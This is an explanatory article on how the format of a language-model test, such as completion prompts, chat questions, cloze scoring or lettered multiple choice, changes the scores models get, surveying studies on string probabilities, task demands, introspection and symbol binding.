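# How wording a test like pretraining text changes the abilities a language model shows

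## What does it mean for a test question to resemble pretraining text?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is after any stretch of text. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of ordinary documents, such as web pages, books and code. This produces a base model. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer in a chat, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chatbots. Tests of both kinds mostly consist of questions, but because the models learned from documents, a tester can also supply the opening of a sentence and look at how the model continues it. The same model can score differently on the same content in these two formats, and people rely on the scores to decide what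 a model can do, including whether it can do anything dangerous.

Next-token probabilities also fix a probability for any longer string. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T as a product:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose the opening "The total area of Lake Victoria is" is followed by "68,800 square kilometres", and the model gives the ending's four tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The ending then has a string probability of 0.108, which a researcher can compare with the figure for "6,880 square kilometres" without asking the model a question. Pretraining adjusts the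 model's parameters to minimise the negative sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities over the training documents, so training on a document makes its wording a little more probable. If enough documents give the lake's area, the right number should become a likely continuation of such a sentence.

Instruction tuning keeps this loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users type. Further stages often follow, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. All of these stages use a chat template, a set of special markers that divide a conversation into turns: the system turn for standing instructions, the user turn for the request and the assistant turn for the reply. The *Salamandra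 Technical Report* (2025) explains that, in one family of models, these markers let the model distinguish the types of message. The template turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens that ends just after the marker opening the assistant's turn, and the model still predicts what comes next, as in pretraining.

The later training changes which continuation is likely. Lambert gives the same unfinished sentence, about who was president of the United States in 2006, to a base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and to Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training. The base model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and an almanac entry for 2009. The tuned model names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both got the fact right, but a careless grader could easily mark the base model's answer wrong.

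A test item has a pretraining-like format when it reads like text that could occur in the pretraining data and its natural continuation is the answer. The second condition matters because questions are common on the web, but the text after one may be another question, a username or an advertisement. Resemblance is a matter of degree, and researchers usually judge it by their sense of what documents look like, since few people outside a model's developer can search the training data.

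### One fact in five formats

A test question can be about the area of Lake Victoria. The figure and the completion wording below come from *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* by Khalil and Mourad (2026).

| Format | Text the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare completion | The total area of Lake Victoria is | 68,800 square kilometres |
| Few-shot completion | The total area of Bodensee is 536 square kilometres. The total area of Lake Superior is 82100 square kilometres. The total area of Lake Victoria is | 68800 square kilometres |
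| Chat question | What is the total area of Lake Victoria in square kilometres? (placed in the user's turn of the chat template) | A reply that gives the figure |
| Lettered multiple choice | What is the total area of Lake Victoria in square kilometres? A. 31,700 B. 58,000 C. 68,800 D. 82,100 Answer: | C |
| True-or-false judgment | True or false: the total area of Lake Victoria is 68,800 square kilometres. Answer: | True |

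Every row depends on the same fact but also requires something more. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call this extra part task demands, a term from developmental psychology for the challenges in a task that are unrelated to the ability being tested. A child may understand a story but fail a test on it because she did not understand the question. Task demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes the task demands and can leave the arithmetic the same.

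The bare completion needs very little setup, but it allows many endings. "About 26,600 square miles" would be sensible, and so would "one of the largest in Africa", though it is clumsy. The model's probability is spread over all the acceptable endings, and a generated continuation may contain no figure at all.

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt to show the model, without any training, which unit and precision to use and where to end the answer. The model still has to pick up the pattern and follow it, and the examples can also bias its answer. Two examples about small lakes, for instance, might push it towards a small number.

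With the chat question, the model has to treat the text as a request, reply in the assistant's role and state the number in a form the grader accepts. It may hedge, ask which measurement the user wants, or answer in square miles. Graders often search the reply for a set phrase or pattern. Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when the test's format does not match the way a model writes.

Lettered multiple choice (the symbol format) is easier in one respect, because the model only has to recognise 68,800 among four options rather than recall it. But it also has to compare the options, keep track of which letter belongs to which number and then produce the letter "C", which is unrelated to lakes. Testers can remove the need to produce a letter by scoring the same item in the cloze format, where they compute the probability of each full answer as a continuation of the question and take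 the most probable one.

The true-or-false item is a metalinguistic prompt, meaning one that requires a judgment about a piece of text. It gives no second number for comparison, so the model needs some standard for how close is close enough. A model that always outputs "True" will get this item right, so a sound test pairs each true statement with a false one.

Guessing alone can make a model's scores differ between these formats. A model that knows 60 facts out of 100 and guesses blindly at the rest would score about 60% on open questions, 70% on items with four options and 80% on true-or-false items. The 20-point gap between the open and true-or-false scores would come from lucky guesses, not from the wording.

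### Wording, readout and model

A format gap is the difference between one model's scores on the same content in two formats. To explain a gap, it helps to separate the wording of the prompt, the readout (how the tester gets the answer), and whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Wording means all the text the model receives, including chat template markers. The readout is either the probability the model assigns to a string or the text it generates.

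Studies often change all of these together. For example, they compare a base model's string probabilities on completions with a chat model's generated answers to questions. If the scores differ, nobody can tell which change caused it. Convention encourages this. According to Lambert, testers commonly use probabilities to score models during pretraining, because base models lack the question-and-answer format, and check generated answers after later training. Limited access to token probabilities encourages it too. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted the paper. For a model behind such an interface, generated text may be the only output left to score.

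The choice of readout can change the result even when the prompt and the model stay the same. Suppose that after "The total area of Lake Victoria is" a model gives the word "one" a probability of 0.5, the string "68,800" 0.1 and the string "6,880" 0.01. A comparison of the two numbers favours the right one by ten to one. Generation that always takes the most probable token starts with "one" and leads to a phrase such as "one of the largest in Africa". As Hu and Frank point out, both readouts draw on the same distribution, but generation also depends on how the tester samples from it and on the absolute probability of the answer. Probability comparisons don't always make a model look more able, though. A model that generates text can write out its reasoning before it answers, which it can't do when the tester reads only the probability of a single letter. The result of a comparison also depends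 on the wrong options, which a researcher can make very easy or very hard to reject.

A fair test of wording therefore keeps the model and the readout the same. In an example from Hu and Levy, a tester measures the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after the words "The keys to the cabinet", then measures them again after a prompt that quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical results, but its training doesn't guarantee this, and any difference is due to the wording. The same design works for Lake Victoria. A tester can give one model both the completion and the question, and compare the probabilities of 68,800 and 6,880 after each.

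A test of the effect of instruction tuning gives the base model and the tuned model the same prompt and reads their answers in the same way. However, the prompt is not equally familiar to both. The base model may have had little or no training on chat markers, and a plain completion prompt differs from the format the tuned model was most recently trained on. No design fully removes this problem, but it is safer to run both the chat and plain versions on both models and see whether the gap between their scores changes.

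### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Performance is what a model does on a particular test, while capability is harder to define. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It is not obvious what trying means for a next-token predictor. One reasonable reading is that a model tries when the text before the answer calls for a correct one, which makes wording part of getting the model to try. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers a more practical definition, a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This is easier to measure, but it ties a capability to the conditions that someone happened to test. The philosophical definition seems better for judging risk, since a user may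 find a prompt that the tester never tried. Under either definition, a capability is a skill rather than a propensity to use it, although the forum post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* concedes that the line is hard to draw precisely.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, lists several techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and choosing the best, and software that guides the model through repeated attempts. Rewording a test takes less effort than almost any other technique. Under-elicitation means that a model scores lower on a test than it could with better elicitation. This is a practical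 worry because, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, people have drawn unsuspected abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

A right answer is easier to interpret than a wrong one because most tasks combine several abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) makes this point about test results in general. To get the lettered item right without luck, a model has to recall the fact, make the comparison and match the number to its letter. A right answer is evidence of all three abilities, while a wrong answer means that at least one was missing but doesn't show which.

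One correct true-or-false answer is almost no evidence of knowledge, because a guess is right half the time. Luck averages out over many items, but errors caused by the format do not. On 100 lettered items with four options each, blind guessing yields about 25 right answers, give or take four or five, so a score of 60 is not luck. A model that knows every answer but cannot match answers to their letters would also score about 25, the same as a model that knows nothing. Adding a thousand more items would measure their scores more precisely but would still not distinguish the two models.

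A correct answer can also mislead, mainly when the model has seen it in training. This matters a great deal for a reasoning problem, but hardly at all for a question about the area of a lake, which tests whether the model remembers the number. A prompt that closely imitates a training document makes it more likely that the model is reproducing one from memory.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones in its guidelines on elicitation. Spurious failures include refusals, bugs and simple formatting mistakes, which a little training or a repair to the test would remove. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure, because it has no obvious fix. METR advises testers to repair the spurious failures and run the task again, or else count the run as a success. It calls these recommendations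 informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published them. Testers can also vary the format as a check. If a model gets the area of Lake Victoria wrong in all four of these formats, as a completion, with examples, as a question and as a choice among four numbers, missing knowledge is by far the simplest explanation, because each format makes different demands.

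## Do a model's probabilities show knowledge that its answers to questions miss?

This question comes from linguistics, where several researchers had asked language models whether sentences were grammatical, got poor answers and concluded that the models knew little grammar. Hu and Levy suspected that the poor answers were due to the questions. They tested six models on the same material, both by directly measuring the probabilities the models assigned to strings and by using metalinguistic prompts, which ask a model about language.

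In the simplest of the four tasks, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" at the end of a sentence about butterflies. In the second, it had to choose between a sensible last word and an absurd one, such as "arrow" and "interview" for something an archer released. The third and fourth tasks used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the third, the prompt contained one sentence, and the model had to judge whether it was good English. In the fourth, the prompt contained both, and the model had to choose the better one.

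Each task had three prompts, each further from plain next-word prediction than the last. In the word tasks, the first prompt asked which word was likely to come next and then quoted the unfinished sentence, so the model's answer fell where the next word would have been. The second described the model as a helpful writing assistant and replaced the question with an instruction. The third put the question and the word "Answer:" after the unfinished sentence, which separated the sentence from the answer. Hu and Levy measured every answer as the probability of the missing word, of "Yes" or "No", or of "1" or "2", so no model lost points for a badly formatted reply.

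The direct measurement gave the best score in nearly every comparison. Hu and Levy also calculated how strongly each method favoured the right answer on each item, and correlated these values between methods. The correlation generally weakened as the prompts became less direct and as the tasks became less like predicting a word. Five of the six models had some instruction tuning, so the cause can't simply be that base models are unused to questions.

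There were exceptions. The smallest model predicted last words best after the second prompt. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 picked the better of two sentences about 60% of the time by direct measurement and about 80% of the time with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a mainly English model had too little context when it saw a Chinese sentence alone, and that the prompts helped by putting more Chinese text before it. If so, a bare string is not always the best format. Worked examples, which the study did not use, might have brought the two methods' results closer together.

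### Why the sentences come in pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "has" and "have" after "Every child". Researchers compare probabilities within such pairs because a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than grammar. For example, a model that knows the rule for pronoun agreement could still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because the first starts in a very common way and the second contains a rare name.

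This example comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, who also work out when the comparison is sound. They assume that a writer has a message *m* to express and either follows the grammar (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

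For a grammatical sentence, one message *m\** dominates the sum and errors are rare, so log P(s) is roughly log P(m\*). Its ungrammatical partner *s′* is one error away, which adds two terms:

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Here ε is the small probability of an error. The term A, which they treat as constant, allows for the number of possible errors and for other messages that could have led to the same faulty sentence. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

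$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log \varepsilon - \log A$$

The probability of the message cancels out, leaving only the drop in probability caused by the error. This works only if both sentences express nearly the same message, and the sentences about Cordelia and "he" do not.

Critics of the method, including the linguist Evelina Leivada, argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner. If probability reflected grammar, they say, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by pooling sentences from five English datasets. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. The formula predicts this overlap, because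 unpaired sentences express very different messages. The critics are right that people don't need the pair. This is an objection to calling the models humanlike, but it doesn't show that they failed to learn the rule.

### Small models lose the most

Hu and Frank asked which models' performance drops most because of task demands. They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size). For word prediction and grammar, they compared a metalinguistic prompt with direct measurement. For number patterns and trick problems, they compared generating an answer with choosing the most probable of several ready-made answers.

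They called the difference between the easier and the harder method the demand gap. Where the result was a percentage of right answers, they measured the gap in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here p_low is the accuracy with low task demands and p_high is the accuracy with high ones. Log odds stretch the scale near 100%. A model with scores of 80% and 60% has a gap of 0.98, and one with scores of 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. Using log odds therefore makes it less likely that the gap shrinks merely because large models score close to 100%.

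The gap tended to shrink as models got larger in all four areas, though the trend was not statistically significant for the trick problems. In one of these problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 in total, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model is asked for the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models strongly favoured tempting answers even when they only had to favour one of two, so an easier test method does not prevent every failure. The gap also stayed flat across model sizes in the Pythia family, perhaps because these models had far less training data than the others.

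More training had a similar effect to larger size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. Its word prediction, measured directly, soon reached a high level and stayed there, while its score on the metalinguistic prompt kept rising. A tester who used only the prompt would have concluded that the model gained the ability later than it did.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters on grammatical pairs. Direct measurement of probabilities was more accurate than prompting in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in larger models, starting at 70 billion. Task demands therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because it would then close in the largest models rather than reverse.

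### Where prompts pull ahead

Pasternak (2026) found a larger reversal in a study of emphasis, reported in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

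In the string-probability test, a model got a pair right if it gave the fitting sentence a higher probability than the other one, given the context. In the forced-choice test, the prompt showed both sentences, labelled A and B, and the model had to pick one. Pasternak ran each pair in both orders and counted it as correct if

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A} \mid C_A)}{P(\text{B} \mid C_A)} + \log\frac{P(\text{B} \mid C_B)}{P(\text{A} \mid C_B)} > 0$$

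where C_A is the prompt that lists the fitting sentence as A, and C_B the one that lists it as B. A fixed bias towards the letter A raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cannot decide the result. A third test showed one sentence at a time and asked for a yes or no.

String probabilities scored above chance in all 17 models and clearly outscored the prompts in the small ones, as earlier work would suggest. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, forced-choice prompts scored much higher than string probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3%, the highest score in the study. Yes-or-no prompts scored lower than forced-choice prompts, especially in larger models. When Pasternak removed the contexts, larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contain some unintended clues, but scores were much higher with the contexts included.

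Pasternak's explanation is that chat models rarely put emphasis in a reply unless something in the conversation invites it. All the marked sentences are therefore improbable as output, which makes their probabilities harder to compare. In forced choice, the marked sentences are part of the input, so it matters less that the model would not have written them. Having both sentences in the input also makes clear what the model has to compare.

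Both sentences in a pair carry the same marker, but its effect on their probabilities cancels out only if the marker is equally surprising in both. Bold type on "book" may be less surprising than bold type on "senator", whatever the question was. These also aren't strict minimal pairs in the sense of Hu and colleagues. Both sentences are grammatical and they express different messages, so the probability of the message doesn't cancel out either.

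Pasternak tested this explanation. If unusual markers are the problem, stranger ones should lower accuracy more for string probabilities than for forced choice. He replaced the eight markers with ten random strings of punctuation, each placed before the emphasised word and repeated in reverse after it. Accuracy generally fell, and it fell more for string probabilities, even after a correction for their often higher starting accuracy. Forced choice was significantly more accurate than string probabilities in five of 34 combinations of model and prompt with the original markers, and in twelve with the invented ones. String probabilities were still more accurate than chance in every model, so the models had learned something about emphasis that extends to markers they had never seen.

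The result supports his explanation, though it covers only one feature of language and no base models. Pasternak also placed the sentences in the assistant's turn of a chat template, so his string probabilities show what a chat assistant is likely to reply, which may differ from how a document would continue. Unprompted bold type and capitals are common in web text, so a base model given plain text might not have the same difficulty.

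### The break-even point for factual questions

Grammar is an unusual subject, because every sentence a model trains on is evidence about it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, made a similar comparison on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, mostly on science, common sense and health. They tested 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. For the prompted test, the model saw the question and the options and had to output a letter. For the other test, a separate language model turned each option into a statement, so that a question about the largest lake in Africa would become "The largest lake in Africa is Lake Victoria", "The largest lake in Africa is Lake Chad" and so on. The model under test read each statement on its own, and its answer was the one with the lowest perplexity:

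$$\text{PPL}(x) = P(x)^{-1/N}$$

P(x) is the string probability of the whole statement and N is its number of tokens, so perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token. A model that gave every token a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. The four-token ending "68,800 square kilometres" has a string probability of 0.108, so its perplexity is 1.74.

Small models often did much better at ranking statements than at answering the prompt. As models grew, ranking accuracy rose slowly and levelled off, while prompted accuracy rose steeply and passed it. Bondielli and colleagues call the model size at which this happens the "prompting break-even point". Instruction-tuned models reach it at smaller sizes than base models, because tuning raises their prompted accuracy and barely changes their ranking of statements. Models also had to be larger to break even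 on SciQ, a set of science questions on which ranking was already 65% to 85% accurate, than on OpenBookQA.

Accuracy measured from probabilities can also improve with scale, as a control experiment on 51 of the models shows. Bondielli and colleagues kept the question and the full list of options in the prompt, but scored each option by its perplexity as a continuation instead of letting the model generate an answer. This is close to the ordinary way of scoring multiple-choice tests by likelihood. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for generated answers, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). The test doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, but the curves look much alike. So the important difference is probably the wording, meaning whether the model sees a question with a list of options or one statement at a time, rather than the scoring method.

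Bondielli and colleagues interpret the pattern as models getting better at turning slight preferences into decisions. The preferences were slight in that the best and second-best statements usually had almost the same perplexity. On this view, instruction tuning teaches the model to act on what it learned in pretraining and changes the underlying probabilities much less.

However, part of the plateau may come from the scoring. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a statement, including those that the statements share, and this can favour a longer wrong answer. Suppose a model gives each of the eight words in "The most common gas in Earth's atmosphere is" a probability of 0.3, then gives "nitrogen" 0.2, "carbon" 0.1 and "dioxide" after "carbon" 0.95. Counting each word as one token, nitrogen is about twice as probable as carbon dioxide. Yet the statement about carbon dioxide has the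 lower perplexity, 3.32 against 3.49, because its predictable last word lowers the average. Bondielli and colleagues checked that their statements kept the meaning and structure of the originals, but they left it to later work to correct for how fluent each option is. Until someone tries such corrections, the plateau shows the limits of this way of ranking statements, but not necessarily the limits of what the models know.

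### One body of knowledge or two?

Hu and Levy borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence (what speakers know about their language) and performance (what they do with that knowledge). On their interpretation, a model's string probabilities reflect its competence, and its answers to prompts are a performance that can fall short of it. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this excuse for language models' errors. He argued that people can correct a slip when they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its errors reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct some errors when the prompt contains examples or when they write out their reasoning. This is a fair reply, although examples can also teach a model something new.

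The reversal in large models, where answers to prompts are sometimes more accurate than string probabilities, is a bigger problem for their interpretation. This should not happen if string probabilities show a model's full competence.

Song and colleagues propose that models have implicit knowledge, which they use to produce text, and explicit knowledge, which they use to answer questions about it. They base this on the finding that both methods were accurate but agreed poorly about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 74.5% by chance and on about 81% with a kappa of 0.25. So the two methods mostly fail on different pairs, and a tester who uses only one of them will miss some of what the model can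 do.

Low agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities could still come from two noisy measurements of the same knowledge, so Song and colleagues also tested for introspection. If a model answers a question about a sentence by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Because models learn from much the same text, their probabilities will be somewhat similar anyway. The comparison is therefore most useful between very similar models, such as two OLMo models trained on the same data in different orders.

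The study found that a model's answers correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of other models. On the 294 grammatical pairs that produced some disagreement, an OLMo model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.13 with its own probabilities and 0.14 with those of the other OLMo models. The result was the same for word prediction in Wikipedia sentences, news sentences, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

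This is a null result, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and the design makes an effect hard to detect. The more similar a model's twin is, the closer their probabilities are, and the less room there is for the model's answers to match its own probabilities better than the twin's. Nonsense and random words were meant to make the models disagree more, but the models' prompted answers on those were more or less random. The test is good evidence against a strong link, in which a model's answers come directly from its own probabilities. A weaker link, in which both methods draw on the same learned rules but add different errors, could easily produce the same result.

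Other research on introspection has not settled the matter. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but only after special training and not when the behaviour involves long responses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models that were supposedly reporting on their internal states. The paper concludes that current evidence does not establish introspection in a strong sense.

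Pasternak accepts that a language model may have two kinds of knowledge but doubts that string probabilities reveal the truer one. A model has to interpret input as well as produce output, and the knowledge it uses for each need not be identical. Prompts would then test something like comprehension, while string probabilities would test something like production. He also considers a more pessimistic explanation, that the model answers questions about grammar by repeating what it has read about English grammar. His own results count somewhat against this, because no grammar book covers emphasis marked with random punctuation.

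In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a base model write poems about animals, then measured the probabilities it gave the same words after other prompts. On average, the probabilities changed about 1.8 times as much when the new prompt asked for a rating of the poem as when it reworded the request to write one. Four other models showed the same pattern. However, a model that used the same knowledge for production and comprehension would show it too. A poem that follows a request to write one was probably written by an assistant, while a poem that someone wants rated could be by anyone, so different words are likely in it.

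The claim that models have two separate bodies of knowledge therefore seems too strong. The two methods agree more than chance predicts, and answers to prompts match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, which would be odd if the methods had nothing in common. The results fit at least as well with partly shared knowledge and different sources of error. A cleaner test would be to train a model on ordinary text that follows an invented grammatical rule but never mentions it. If the model's probabilities then followed the rule but its answers to questions did not, the case for two bodies of knowledge would be much stronger.

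## How much does the layout of a multiple-choice question change the score?

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to compare language models, and a tester can score the same question in either the cloze format or the symbol format. In the cloze format, the model never sees the options side by side. The tester gives it the question followed by one option, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of that option's tokens, and repeats this for every option. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. For a question *q* and an option *a* with *n* tokens, the raw score is

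$$\text{raw}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

An option's total score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Log probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers the total and long options start at a disadvantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the total by the number of tokens. Some testers divide by the number of characters instead.

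The correction can change which answer the model picks. Suppose the question is which energy source is renewable. The model gives "solar", a single token, a log-probability of −2.0. It gives the two tokens of "natural gas" −2.6 and −0.4, a total of −3.0, so "solar" has the higher raw score. After normalisation, "solar" stays at −2.0 but "natural gas" rises to −1.5, and the model gets the question wrong. The predictable second word raises the average, as with "carbon dioxide" earlier.

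Normalisation changes real scores too. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) scored GPT-3 with and without it, using the same model and prompts. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, normalisation raised the score from 57.6% to 77.2%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the score from 73.5% to 67.0%.

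In the symbol format, the tester lists all the options in the prompt, each with a letter before it, and compares the probabilities the model gives those letters as the next token. Each letter is one token long, so the tester doesn't need to normalise for length. The model can also compare the options before it answers, which it can't do in the cloze format.

### Eight benchmarks in both formats

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, half of them base models, on eight benchmarks in both letter and cloze formats, with length normalisation for cloze. The models had 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, they scored 23 to 36 points higher with letters on five sets of questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. They scored higher with cloze on three benchmarks that ask for a continuation or a missing piece of text,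 with gaps ranging from 7 points on WinoGrande to 36 on HellaSwag. The table gives average accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks, with no examples and with ten.

| Benchmark | What the model has to choose | Symbol, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Symbol, ten examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The ending of a passage | 34.4% | 70.8% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| PIQA | A way to reach a practical goal | 60.3% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
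| MMLU | The answer to an exam question | 63.6% | 40.1% | 66.5% | 48.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | The answer to an everyday question | 69.4% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 69.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between the tasks. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so cloze scoring suits a test that asks for a continuation. But exam questions often depend on the list of options. A "Which of the following" question has no clear answer without the list, and "none of the above" is meaningless without the other options.

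This is probably right, but the layout of the prompts also explains part of the gaps. The cloze version of an MMLU or CommonsenseQA item gives only the question, without the "Answer:" cue that the symbol version includes. A single example, which shows the model that an answer comes next, raises the average cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 39.7% to 61.5%. With ten examples, the symbol version is only about four points ahead on CommonsenseQA. It is still 18 points ahead on MMLU, which fits the idea that seeing the options helps with exam questions.

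HellaSwag's symbol prompt lists four endings and finishes with "Completion:", but nothing in it indicates that the answer should be a letter. Without examples, 14 of the 22 models scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%. These scores are very weak evidence of whether the models could tell a good ending from a bad one. With one example, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 26.9% to 87.0%, above its cloze score of 75.6%. With ten examples, eight of the models scored higher with the symbol prompt than with cloze, compared with one model without examples.

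Adding examples to the prompt did not help every model. Llama 3.2 1B stayed at about 25% on HellaSwag with letters, and its symbol score on CommonsenseQA fell from 51.7% with no examples to 28.7% with ten.

### A classifier that may have had the answer key

Lee and colleagues also tried to choose the better format for each question. They ran a model on training questions in both formats and labelled each question with the format in which the model answered correctly. If it was correct in both, they chose the format in which the top option had a clearly larger lead, and they dropped questions that the model failed in both. They then trained a small text classifier on these labels. Compared with using the better single format throughout, the classifier raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It made little difference on most other benchmarks and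 lowered accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 points. A classifier trained on people's judgments of which format suited a question lowered most scores, including a drop of 17 points on OpenBookQA. Lee and colleagues conclude that tests with one fixed format underestimate what models can do.

However, they list the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the correct option, the classifier has the answer key, and there is an easy way to exploit it. Take a model that always outputs "A" in the symbol format. The classifier only has to send it the questions whose answer is A in that format, where it can't fail, and all the others in the cloze format. If *s* is the model's symbol accuracy and *c* its cloze accuracy, the combined score should be about

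$$s + (1 - s)\,c$$

For Llama 3.2 1B on HellaSwag, *s* is 25.1% and *c* is 62.7%, so the formula gives 72.1%, and the reported score is 71.8%. On PIQA, the formula gives 88.1% and the reported score is 88.4%. These close matches are strong evidence that the choice of format depended on which option was right.

When the classifier learned from the labels of three other models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 40.0% on WinoGrande. It scores 50.7% with letters and 55.7% with cloze, and guessing gives 50%. A classifier whose outputs were unrelated to the correct answers would be very unlikely to score that far below 50%. The low score would make sense if the three models tended to output one letter and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the other.

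Alternatively, the description of the inputs may be imprecise, and the classifier may never have had the key. It could still have learned to solve the questions, because its training labels depended on which option was correct. The gains would then show the classifier's ability rather than the tested model's. Rerunning the classifier without the index and with the options in a new order would help show what it learned. On SocialIQA, a benchmark absent from its training, the average gain was only 0.07 points. None of this affects the comparison of the two fixed formats, which did not use the classifier.

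### Attaching an answer to its letter

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) gave the name "symbol binding" to the ability to connect each option with its letter. A model that always outputs "A" lacks this ability. In one of their examples, the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability. When they reversed the order, GPT-3 still gave "A" the highest probability, though "A" now meant French beans.

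Robinson and colleagues measured binding, a model's ability to connect each answer with its letter, by showing the model the same question with its options in every possible order and finding the answer it chose most often. The model's score is the share of orders in which it chose that answer. A question with four options has 24 orders, so a model that always outputs "A" picks each answer in six of them and scores 25%. A model that always picks the same answer scores 100% even if that answer is wrong, so the score measures binding separately from knowledge. On a set of science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25% and GPT-3 did better. Two models made by training GPT-3 further did about twice as well as GPT-3: Codex, trained on code, and the largest InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs often refer to items by a key or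 a position in a list.

Whether lettered options raise or lower a model's score depends on binding, the model's ability to match each letter to its answer. On OpenBookQA, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best kind of cloze scoring, while Codex scored 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with cloze scoring. Across 20 datasets, Codex scored an average of 9.7 points higher with letters than with cloze scoring when the prompt contained several examples.

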